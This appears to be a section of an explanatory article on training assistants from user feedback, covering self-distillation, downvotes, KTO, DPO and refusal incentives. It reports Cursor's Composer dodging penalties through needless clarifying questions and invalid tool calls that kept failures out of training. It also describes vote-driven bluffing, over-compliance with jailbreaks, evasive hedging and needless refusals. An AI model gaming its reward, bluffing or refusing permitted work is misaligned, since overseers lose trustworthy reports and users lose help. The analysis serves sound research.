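Their method, a form of hindsight self-distillation, starts by recording the probability the model gave each token of its answer. It then adds the user's next message to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one again, and the method records how likely each token is now that the model knows what the user will say. Each token's advantage is

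log[π(token | context, follow-up) / π(token | context)],

where π is the model's probability for the token and "context" means the conversation up to that point, including the earlier tokens of the answer.

For example, a user asks for an email to a colleague, gets one that begins "Hey", and asks for a more formal version. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Advantage |
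|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 |
| "project" | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |

Training makes "Hey" much less likely in similar contexts and "project" slightly more likely. "Distillation" means training one model to imitate another's predictions. Here the model imitates the predictions it made when it could see the user's reply.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 *WildFeedback* conversations, which contained around 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the small models were learning from other models' mistakes. The table gives benchmark scores before and after training.

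| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
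| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest is 8.2 points, for Qwen3-4B on general requests, possibly in part because the researchers used that model to choose the learning rate. Qwen3-4B also got worse at hard maths and coding.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its scores on the other benchmarks also fell, so the improvement didn't come from copying those answers. The choice of conversations also mattered. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on general requests and 1.5 on hard maths and coding when trained on *WildFeedback*, whose conversations were selected for signs of feedback. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it gained 1.4 points on general requests and lost 0.6 on hard maths and coding.

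These benchmarks measure the quality of whole answers, so they can't show whether the method penalized the right tokens. The researchers examined that in 24 example conversations. When the user's next message was relevant, the penalties fell on sensible tokens, such as "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" in the informal email. When the user changed the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4, the advantages were close to zero.

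However, some of them were slightly positive, as if moving on were a sign of mild approval. That could be a problem, because many of the dissatisfied users in *ThoughtTrace* carried on without complaining. The method also uses each message to score only the answer just before it, so if a user's fifth message complains about the assistant's second answer, any penalty falls on the fourth.

Hindsight self-distillation finds the tokens that the model would change if it took the user's message into account, whether or not the user is right. If the café owner replies "That's wrong" to an accurate forecast, the model may assign that forecast a lower probability, just as it would a real error. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that guide how the model interprets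 feedback.

### Why a bare vote gives this method little to work with

Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their method for written follow-up messages, so we can only infer how it would handle a bare downvote. A company could replace the follow-up with a sentence saying the user disliked the answer. But the method compares what the model would write with and without the new information, and that sentence provides very little information.

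Suppose an answer about the café contains ten figures, and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that each figure does have a 0.95 chance of being right, independently of the others. If the user writes "The rent is wrong", the probability of the rent figure might fall to 0.05, an advantage of −2.94, while the probabilities of the other nine stay at 0.95.

If the model is told only that at least one figure is wrong, the chance that any particular figure is wrong rises from 5% to 0.05 / 0.40, or about 12.5%, because the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The probability of each figure falls from 0.95 to about 0.875, an advantage of −0.08. The penalty is again uniform, with all ten figures penalized by the same small amount. A real downvote would be even less informative, because the user might have objected to something other than the figures.

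The model would sometimes penalise parts of an answer unequally. If it already had low confidence in one figure, that figure would get a larger penalty. If it associated downvotes with long answers or bad news, it might penalise those instead, regardless of what this user disliked.

The closest experiment supports this reasoning, though it used a different method. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model criticise a smaller model's first attempt at a problem. The smaller model then tried again, and was trained to produce the improved answer on its first attempt. On logic puzzles about who is lying, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 5.8% to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for reinforcement learning that used only a score. The method worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence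 that only marked the previous answer as correct or incorrect. Those sentences were also more reliable than downvotes, because they concerned only correctness.

A company could instead have the model guess the reason for a downvote and use the guess as the follow-up message. Li and colleagues tried something similar on science questions. They had a model with 8 billion parameters criticise its own failed answers, then used the critiques for hindsight self-distillation. The model averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers alone. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when they also trained the model to make better use of critiques.

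But these questions had definite answers, so it was certain that the model had made a mistake. A downvote doesn't provide that certainty, and the model might find a nonexistent fault in a good answer. Self-distillation also failed in two of the researchers' other tests, one on difficult maths and one with a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better in both.

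### One vote after many steps

Assistants increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching, running code or filling in forms. If an agent takes 40 steps to plan a trip and one of them is wrong, penalising every step equally also penalises the 39 correct ones, each of which may be hundreds of tokens long.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to divide the result of a whole task among its steps. After the task ends, a second language model reviews each step and what happened afterwards, then writes advice for that step. The method adds the advice to the agent's prompt and measures how much the probability of each possible action changes. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the basis for the action's advantage, as in hindsight self-distillation.

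The researchers first tested this in a simulated corridor, where an agent has to fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. They could calculate the true advantage of every move. The standard method estimates it by averaging the results of attempts, and their method was about as accurate with 10 attempts as the standard one was with 1,000. A language model has already learned that keys open doors, so it doesn't have to discover this by trial and error.

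In four harder tasks on a two-dimensional grid, agents trained with this method needed about a tenth as many steps as a similar-sized language model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Giving every step the final score worked well only on the easiest task, where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time.

The method also tolerated bad advice. In one test, the researchers replaced the second model's advice with simple statements about whether to keep or change each action, and deliberately made some of them wrong. The agent still learned well when only 70% of the statements were right. Those errors were random, so they could average out, but wrong guesses about downvotes may all be biased in the same direction, as when the names of medicines were blamed.

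Chat assistants are also harder to analyse than these agents, which had a short list of possible actions at each step. An assistant can write almost anything, so a company would have to estimate the change from a sample of possible actions. The grid tasks also had a clear goal, whereas a user may downvote a trip that the assistant planned exactly as requested.

Unlike most chat answers, most of an agent's actions produce a result, such as an error message or a page of search results, which can reveal a fault long before the user votes. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied hindsight self-distillation to these results instead of the user's next message. The paper tested two small models on simulated customer service for a shop, giving each model four attempts at every task.

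| Training | Success, smaller model | Success, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 35.7% |
| Self-distillation with the results of actions | 30.4% | 36.8% |
| The same, plus the true outcome and a success or failure label | 22.5% | 30.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on final success | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Self-distillation while also learning to predict the results | 38.7% | 43.2% |

Telling the model how the whole task had turned out made it worse than no training at all. This may be because the outcome doesn't show which step to change, so the model may have changed steps that were fine. But the researchers added the label together with other information about the correct outcome, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect.

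Learning to predict the results of its actions helped much more. When the researchers let the smaller model see those results in advance, it succeeded on 46.7% of tasks if it had also learned to predict results and 30.1% if it hadn't. This suggests a model has to understand how its actions lead to results before it can learn much from hindsight.

The results of an agent's actions can't reveal every fault. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the airline's website returns an ordinary confirmation. The traveller may be the first to notice, and if they leave only a downvote, the company has to compare the original request with all 40 of the agent's steps to find where the date went wrong.

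## What training on a bare penalty does to a model

A company that can't find the fault in a downvoted answer can still train the model to give that answer less often. But the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. A bare downvote doesn't show which answers should become more likely, so the model's existing tendencies largely determine which ones do.

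### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model can answer the café owner in three ways. It gives a direct verdict with probability 0.6, a hedged answer that avoids a verdict with probability 0.3, and a refusal with probability 0.1. The model has a score for each answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. After a downvote on the direct answer, the standard policy-gradient rule changes the score of each answer i by

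−η(dᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the answer's probability, dᵢ is 1 for the downvoted answer and 0 for the others, and η is the step size.

With a step size of 1, the direct answer's score falls by 0.4, while the hedged answer's rises by 0.3 and the refusal's by 0.1. Multiplying each response's old probability by e raised to the change in that response's score gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing these by their total gives the new probabilities.

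| | Direct | Hedged | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one downvote on the direct answer | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After two | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

After one downvote, the hedged answer is already the most likely, at 0.441 compared with 0.438 for the downvoted answer, though nobody endorsed it. It gained more than the refusal only because it started out more likely. If refusal had started at 0.3 and hedging at 0.1, the same downvote would have made refusal the most likely answer.

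The numbers would also be the same whether the owner disliked the verdict or had spotted a wrong figure for the rent. If the rent was wrong, the best response is a direct answer with the correct figure. A real model could write that answer, but the penalty might make it less likely too, because it would share most of its words with the downvoted one.

Training on old votes can also reduce answers nobody complained about. Suppose the downvote was on a refusal by an earlier version that refused more often. Applying it to the current model would cut refusals from 0.10 to 0.03 and raise direct answers from 0.60 to 0.71, but it would also cut hedged answers from 0.30 to 0.26. The refusal's score would drop by 0.9, more than twice as much as the direct answer's did when that was downvoted, because the rule penalizes rare answers more heavily.

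*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) proves that a penalty's push can grow without limit in systems that choose their actions from a bell curve. The further a penalised action is from the curve's centre, the harder the penalty pushes the centre away. In the three-answer example, the push on a score can't exceed the step size, but it doesn't fade as the answer becomes rarer.

### When penalties alone are enough

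Penalties can work very well without any praise if they always fall on wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 7,500 maths problems, using a program to check each answer. Training only on wrong answers raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy on new problems to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, a standard method that learns from both right and wrong answers. Training only on right answers didn't improve Qwen3-4B. It improved the other model's first attempts but made its answers less varied, and when given more than eight attempts at each problem, that model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

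As in the café example, penalising a wrong answer shifts its probability to other answers the model was already likely to give, and on these problems those were often right. Qwen3-4B could already score 94.5% in a mode that lets it reason at length first, so the training mostly brought out an existing ability. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that penalties should work in general, because errors can be listed one by one while good answers depend on the context.

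This may not extend to user votes, because the maths program was right about every answer, whereas users sometimes downvote good ones, as on the paper-review website. If the café verdict was correct, penalising it moves probability to worse answers.

If a penalty makes another wrong answer more likely, the model soon gives that answer, and the program penalizes it too. Users check less reliably. They may find a hedged answer mildly annoying but seldom vote on it, in which case it keeps the probability it gained. Another difference is that Zhu and colleagues trained each model on answers it had just written, while users' votes are often on answers from an older version.

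Users also usually see only one answer. GRPO has the model write several answers to each problem and scores each against the group's average. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) points out that the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because every score equals the average. A single downvoted answer is a group of one, so the model would learn nothing from it either. The company needs something to compare that answer with, such as votes on other answers.

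### Learning from votes alone

A reward model trained on votes makes that comparison possible. Han and colleagues used their reward model of heart reactions to train an assistant, which wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

Training a model on answers chosen by a reward model can change it very differently from a single penalty. Suppose the reward model predicts downvote rates of 9% for the direct café answer, 4% for the hedged one and 2% for the refusal. Choosing the answer with the lowest predicted rate from four samples would yield a refusal 34% of the time, a hedged answer 53% of the time and a direct answer 13% of the time. One downvote raised refusals from 10% to 12%, but if the model learned to copy the chosen answers, refusals would rise from 10% to 34%.

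The method in effect treats whatever predicts votes as their cause. Han and colleagues limited the damage by giving hearts a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for a reward model of helpfulness and 0.3 for one of safety. Across ten versions of the assistant, the average score from their model for predicting hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. This shows that the model could compare versions of an assistant, which is easier than ranking two answers to the same question.

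KTO, the method that learns from answers marked "desirable" or "undesirable", doesn't need a reward model. Let r be the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference copy. The loss for one answer is

- λ_D[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if it is desirable
- λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is undesirable

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, β controls how quickly it rises, and λ_D and λ_U are weights. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model currently writes, so it measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy. KTO estimates it cheaply by matching prompts with answers to other prompts.

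The reference point, z₀, is meant to stop crude changes. If the model raises r for a desirable answer by changing its behaviour in general, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. The protection is weaker for undesirable answers because their loss falls as z₀ − r grows. A crude change that lowers r and raises z₀ therefore reduces the loss in two ways.

Unlike the plain penalty, KTO almost stops pushing an answer down once it has become unlikely enough. With β at 0.1, the push is strongest when r equals z₀, and falls to 42% of its maximum when r is 20 lower and to 3% when r is 50 lower. The push also fades when r is far above z₀, so a downvote has little effect on an answer that the rest of the training strongly favours. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this helps protect against wrong labels, but acknowledge that it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that it needs.

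The KTO paper recommends choosing the weights so that the desirable examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. With ten downvotes for every upvote, each upvote would count 10 to 15 times as much as a downvote. In one test, KTO with 90% of the desirable examples removed still did better than a leading method that trained on all the original pairs.

This rule corrects for the numbers of upvotes and downvotes but not for who votes. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, users cast ten downvotes and nine upvotes, so KTO's rule would give an upvote 1.1 to 1.7 times the weight of a downvote. Weighting by voting propensity gave an upvote ten times the weight of a downvote.

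KTO doesn't infer the cause of a downvote, and when people disagree about an answer, its default settings favour the majority. If most café owners dislike bad news, a model trained with KTO will learn to avoid giving it. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. Their experiments used research datasets, mostly comparisons that they split into single labels, so the results don't show how well KTO works on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from a product.

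### Supplying a better answer

A company can also pair the disliked answer with a better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs, minimises

−log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]),

with r and σ defined as in KTO. The difficulty is finding the better answer, since the user supplied only the bad one.

In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 finds messages in logged chats that express dissatisfaction, summarises what the user seems to want, and writes a new answer with that summary as an instruction. A model is then trained to prefer the new answer to the original. The process produced 20,281 such pairs. It relies on the user's message revealing the cause and on GPT-4 reading it correctly. When GPT-4 and human experts labelled dissatisfaction, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.50 out of 1, though agreement among the experts was about the same. Because some users want harmful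 content, GPT-4 was also told to keep its answers safe.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods developed at Meta. In the first, the model rewrites its own answer using the user's next message. The second summarises what a user has liked in earlier conversations, has the model write 64 answers to a request, and uses a reward model to pick the best and worst for that user. The second method doesn't need a complaint, so it could help with a bare downvote from someone with a long history, if past preferences explain the vote.

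Both papers compared their methods with similar training that didn't use users' feedback. The *WildFeedback* baseline used prompts from existing collections, with GPT-4 writing two answers and choosing the better one. Meta's baselines either generated new answers without the complaint or scored answers without the summary of the user. The *WildFeedback* rows show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the Meta rows show how often an LLM judge preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original.

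| Method and model | Untrained | Trained without users' feedback | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WildFeedback*, Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| *WildFeedback*, Llama 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| *WildFeedback*, Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Meta, rewritten answers | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Meta, users' past preferences | 32.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% |

Qwen 2 did slightly better when trained without users' feedback. In the other four rows, training without feedback achieved 71% to 82% of the improvement that training with it did. Feedback therefore seems to help, but much less than a comparison with the untrained model suggests.

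Meta's rewriting method also depended heavily on filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without filtering, the improvement on their test of users' preferences shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. So in practice, which complaints affected training depended on a reward model trained on other people's preferences.

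In a separate test, simulated users pointed out mistakes in maths solutions without correcting them, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These comments are closer to a downvote, but every one was justified and identified where the problem was.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs the least information about the cause. It takes an answer that dissatisfied a user, has the current model write a new one, and trains the model to prefer the new answer. It then repeats the process with the updated model. The method assumes only that the new answer is better. In the main version, the model could see the user's complaint, but it did almost as well when it saw only the original request, so the method could work with bare downvotes.

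Before using DRIFT, the researchers trained the model on 491 pairs from conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after the assistant revised its answer. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
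| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

DRIFT accounts for most of the gain on WildBench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, more than half the gain came from the 491 pairs, whose better answers real users had approved. DRIFT added only 0.6 points after the correction for length.

It is also unclear how much the model learned from users' dissatisfaction. ChatGPT wrote the rejected answers and the new model wrote the chosen ones, so training could have rewarded any difference between their styles. If both models got the café's rent wrong, the new model would learn nothing about the rent from that pair. The researchers did not test a method that used answers users liked as the rejected ones, which would have helped to separate the effect of dissatisfaction from the effect of style.

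*WildReward* trains a reward model on users' replies and uses it to find better answers. A language model sorts the replies into rejection, correction, continued engagement and clear satisfaction, numbered 1 to 4, and discards unclear cases, leaving about 186,000 examples. The reward model predicts the chances that an answer will rate above levels 1, 2 and 3. The answer's score is one plus the sum of these chances, so chances of 90%, 40% and 5% give a score of 2.35.

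The method assumes that users' reactions reflect the quality of the answer. It counts a follow-up question on the same subject as mild approval, which is doubtful because people in *ThoughtTrace* mostly continued the conversation regardless of what they privately thought. The one exception is for complaints about justified refusals. The researchers corrected 572 labels on such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and measured how often the reward model then preferred the right answer.

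| Training data | Unsafe requests, where it should prefer a refusal | Harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

A tiny number of labels had a huge effect. The corrections also made the reward model much more likely to prefer refusals to harmless requests.

The researchers used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when Llama wrote all its answers, four per prompt, before training began, which is another reason to be cautious about old votes.

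### When an unintended answer becomes more likely

Training on a better answer alongside the rejected one doesn't guarantee that the model will give the better answer. DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the rejected answer's from 0.30 to 0.05. The chosen answer is now four times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.3 times, but the total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.30 to 0.75.

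In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They showed models a statement and trained them on a single pair of one-word replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words including "No" and "Never" became more likely.

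This happens because a model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. Suppose it represents each word by a single number for disagreement, which is 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". It scores a word by multiplying this number by another that represents the conversation. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" changes the conversation's number by 1 − 2 = −1. The score of "Never" then falls by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which raises "No" relative to "Never" as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1, so the model has also learned to disagree less.

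A bare penalty on "Never" can have the same effect. It changes the conversation's number by the average number for the words the model would use, minus the number for "Never". If the model says "No" 85% of the time, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 5%, the average is 1, so the change is again 1 − 2 = −1. Razin and colleagues didn't test KTO and left open whether it has this problem.

A more serious case occurred when two models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request and was trained to favor refusals over other answers. But for more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the model learned to favor one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from refusing 74.4% of requests to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT went from 80.5% to 54.8%.

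The researchers prevented the fall in refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs whose two answers the model represented least similarly. Refusals then became more common. Adding a term that directly rewarded the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changed the probabilities of answers with related meanings in other pairs, and suggested this as a cause of displacement.

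Risky pairs are hard to spot by reading. The number of words that differed between two answers didn't predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The riskiest pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. A company would create pairs with a longer rejected answer by shortening answers that users found wordy.

Penalising a wrong attempt can also make a correct one less likely if the two are nearly identical. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes this happening to a search agent trained with GRPO. The agent gave the right answer, "North Queensland Cowboys", in one attempt and was penalised for answering only "North Queensland" in another that was otherwise nearly the same.

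Yet such near misses can be valuable. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models learn much more from answers that are almost right than from random wrong ones. A long answer with one wrong date is an example of a near miss. Before training on many downvotes of such answers, a company could correct a few of them and check whether a trial run makes the model more or less likely to produce the corrected versions.

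## When the model learns to refuse, evade or over-comply

Training on downvotes can increase or decrease refusals. In the three-answer café example, a downvote on the direct verdict made refusal slightly more likely, and a downvote on a refusal made refusal much less likely. Over many votes, whether refusals increase or decrease depends mainly on how often users downvote refusals compared with wrong answers.

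### When answering pays

Suppose users upvote right answers 1% of the time, downvote wrong answers 10% of the time, downvote refusals 3% of the time, and cast no other votes. Training counts an upvote as +1 and a downvote as −1. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

0.01p − 0.10(1 − p) = 0.11p − 0.10,

and refusing earns −0.03. Answering is better when p is above 0.07 / 0.11, or about 64%. At 80% confidence the model should answer, and at 50% it should refuse. The threshold moves a long way if users become more or less tolerant of refusals.

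| How often users downvote refusals | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% |
| 3% | 64% |
| 10% | 0% |

In the last row, a refusal gets the same penalty as an answer that is certain to be wrong, so the model should never refuse. Training would push a real model in the same direction, even though it doesn't do this calculation, provided something in the model tracks how likely it is to be right.

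None of these thresholds reflects the consequences of a wrong answer. A 36% chance of error is fine for a film recommendation and terrible for a medicine dose, but the votes could be the same for both.

The calculation also assumes that users notice errors. Suppose they notice only one in five and treat the rest as right answers. A wrong answer then gets a downvote 2% of the time and an upvote 0.8% of the time, so it earns −0.012 on average. A refusal earns −0.03, so the model does better by answering even when its answer is certain to be wrong. Votes therefore encourage bluffing most on subjects where users can't check the answer, which are often the subjects they most need help with.

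### How users react to refusals

The best evidence that users penalize refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison website behind the LMSYS conversations. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the answers in 49,938 comparisons. The classifier was 88% accurate on answers held out from training. It distinguished between refusals on ethical grounds, refusals citing an inability to help, and answers that came with a caveat.

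| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a caveat about ability | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Refusal citing inability | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Many of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the refused prompts, some of which were requests for jokes or for help cheating in video games. But refusals rarely won even when the tool had flagged the prompt (11% of the time, compared with 7% when it had not). A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to give low scores to proper refusals as well as unnecessary ones.

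These figures aren't downvote rates. Arena users saw a refusal beside another model's answer, which often showed that the request could be met. Someone who sees only the refusal might move on without downvoting it. Arena users are also often testing models rather than trying to get something done.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people do after a refusal when they have no second answer to compare it with. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes meets it. In one pair of conversations, two users sent Vicuna-13b the same prompt asking for a violent speech by a gangster. The user who got a refusal left, and the other kept chatting. Kireyev estimated how much a refusal in the first answer changes the chance that the user writes again, using thousands of conversations from LMSYS and WildChat and adjusting for the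 prompt's text and riskiness.

Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimates assume that nothing else about the request affected both the refusal and the user's decision to leave, which is plausible for identical prompts but less certain for similar ones.

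For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only about 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. A company that compared raw downvote rates for refusals and answers could likewise blame refusals for the habits of the people who receive them.

A user who keeps writing after a refusal may still be unhappy. In a set of risky GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals appeared to make another message more likely, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Of those that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A system that treated continued conversation as approval would reward refusals that frustrated users into sending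 more messages.

### Why complaints show a different pattern

Liu and colleagues found that refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, which seems to conflict with this. By Bayes' rule, their finding implies that a refusal was no more likely than other answers to draw a complaint.

One explanation is that refused users leave without complaining. Liu and colleagues used the same two collections as Kireyev and looked for complaints in the user's next message, which a user who gives up never sends. Their samples also contained few refusals. They found the refusals by grouping similar answers, and these made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. Among 1,000 answers, that is about 25 refusals in LMSYS and fewer than ten in WildChat, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

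Still, refusals were too rare in these logs to explain more than a small share of dissatisfaction, though they could explain a much larger share on a subject where the model refuses often.

Praise in these logs was risky too, because some users praised the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. The researchers found this when they read the requests that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised conversations in LMSYS were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Some users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

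An assistant trained on this praise would learn to over-comply, meaning it would fulfill requests it should refuse, even if no user ever downvoted a refusal. The same applies to the heart reactions that Han and colleagues used, because users seldom give one to a refusal, so a refusal scores badly even if nobody objected to it.

### Evasion as a way to avoid blame

Besides answering or refusing, a model can hedge, change the subject or ask a question. Suppose users downvote a vague answer 1% of the time and never upvote it. Under the original vote rates, a vague answer always scores better than a refusal, and a direct answer scores better than a vague one only above 82% confidence. If the model instead asks a question that nobody votes on, the threshold rises to 91%.

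Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, encountered this problem while training its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that collects these reactions, updates the model and can release a new version about every five hours. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to users' code. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

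Asking a clarifying question is often right when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk, Cursor's reward kept encouraging Composer to ask questions, no matter how many it was already asking. Cursor says the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if it had done nothing. Its staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Composer also learned a cruder way to avoid negative feedback, by making invalid calls to the tools it uses for things like reading files and running commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began making such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

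In both cases, the model avoided a penalty by producing output that didn't count toward the reward. A chat assistant trained on votes has many ways to do this, because most answers get no vote.

Cursor's account is unusually direct evidence because the company could see the reward, the behaviour and the effect of the fix. But the company used signals such as whether an edit stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied reply, not thumbs votes, and the account doesn't report how much editing fell. In an A/B test of one version, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. A model could improve both numbers by avoiding difficult edits, so the rate of editing has to be measured too.

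A partial answer isn't always evasive. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Compared with a flat refusal, giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half. The model's response strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%.

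That is encouraging for designing refusals but less so for learning from votes. If people barely take intent into account, their ratings can't show which users the model should have helped in full. A chemistry student and a poisoner might both be content with the same partial answer, even though the student should have received a complete one.

Explanations help too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants who received explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than those whose assistant never refused. Pasch found that ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or engaged more closely with the request. Some downvotes on refusals may therefore be reactions to a curt or preachy tone, which the company could fix without changing what the model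 refuses.

### When developers become too cautious

Developers can also push a model towards refusal by misreading complaints. Suppose an assistant's answers about medicines draw many downvotes because they are hard to follow. If the developers conclude that the answers are dangerous, they might train the model to send people to a doctor instead. Downvotes could then fall, which would seem to confirm their conclusion, even though users who wanted to understand their prescription would get nothing useful.

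The tension between being helpful and being harmless is well known, and Kireyev cites a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training an assistant to be both. Current models still handle it very differently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about designing proteins, in groups of three that set the same task for targets of increasing risk. For example, the prompts in one group asked for a protein that would bind to a human protein, a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, or a bacterial toxin. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

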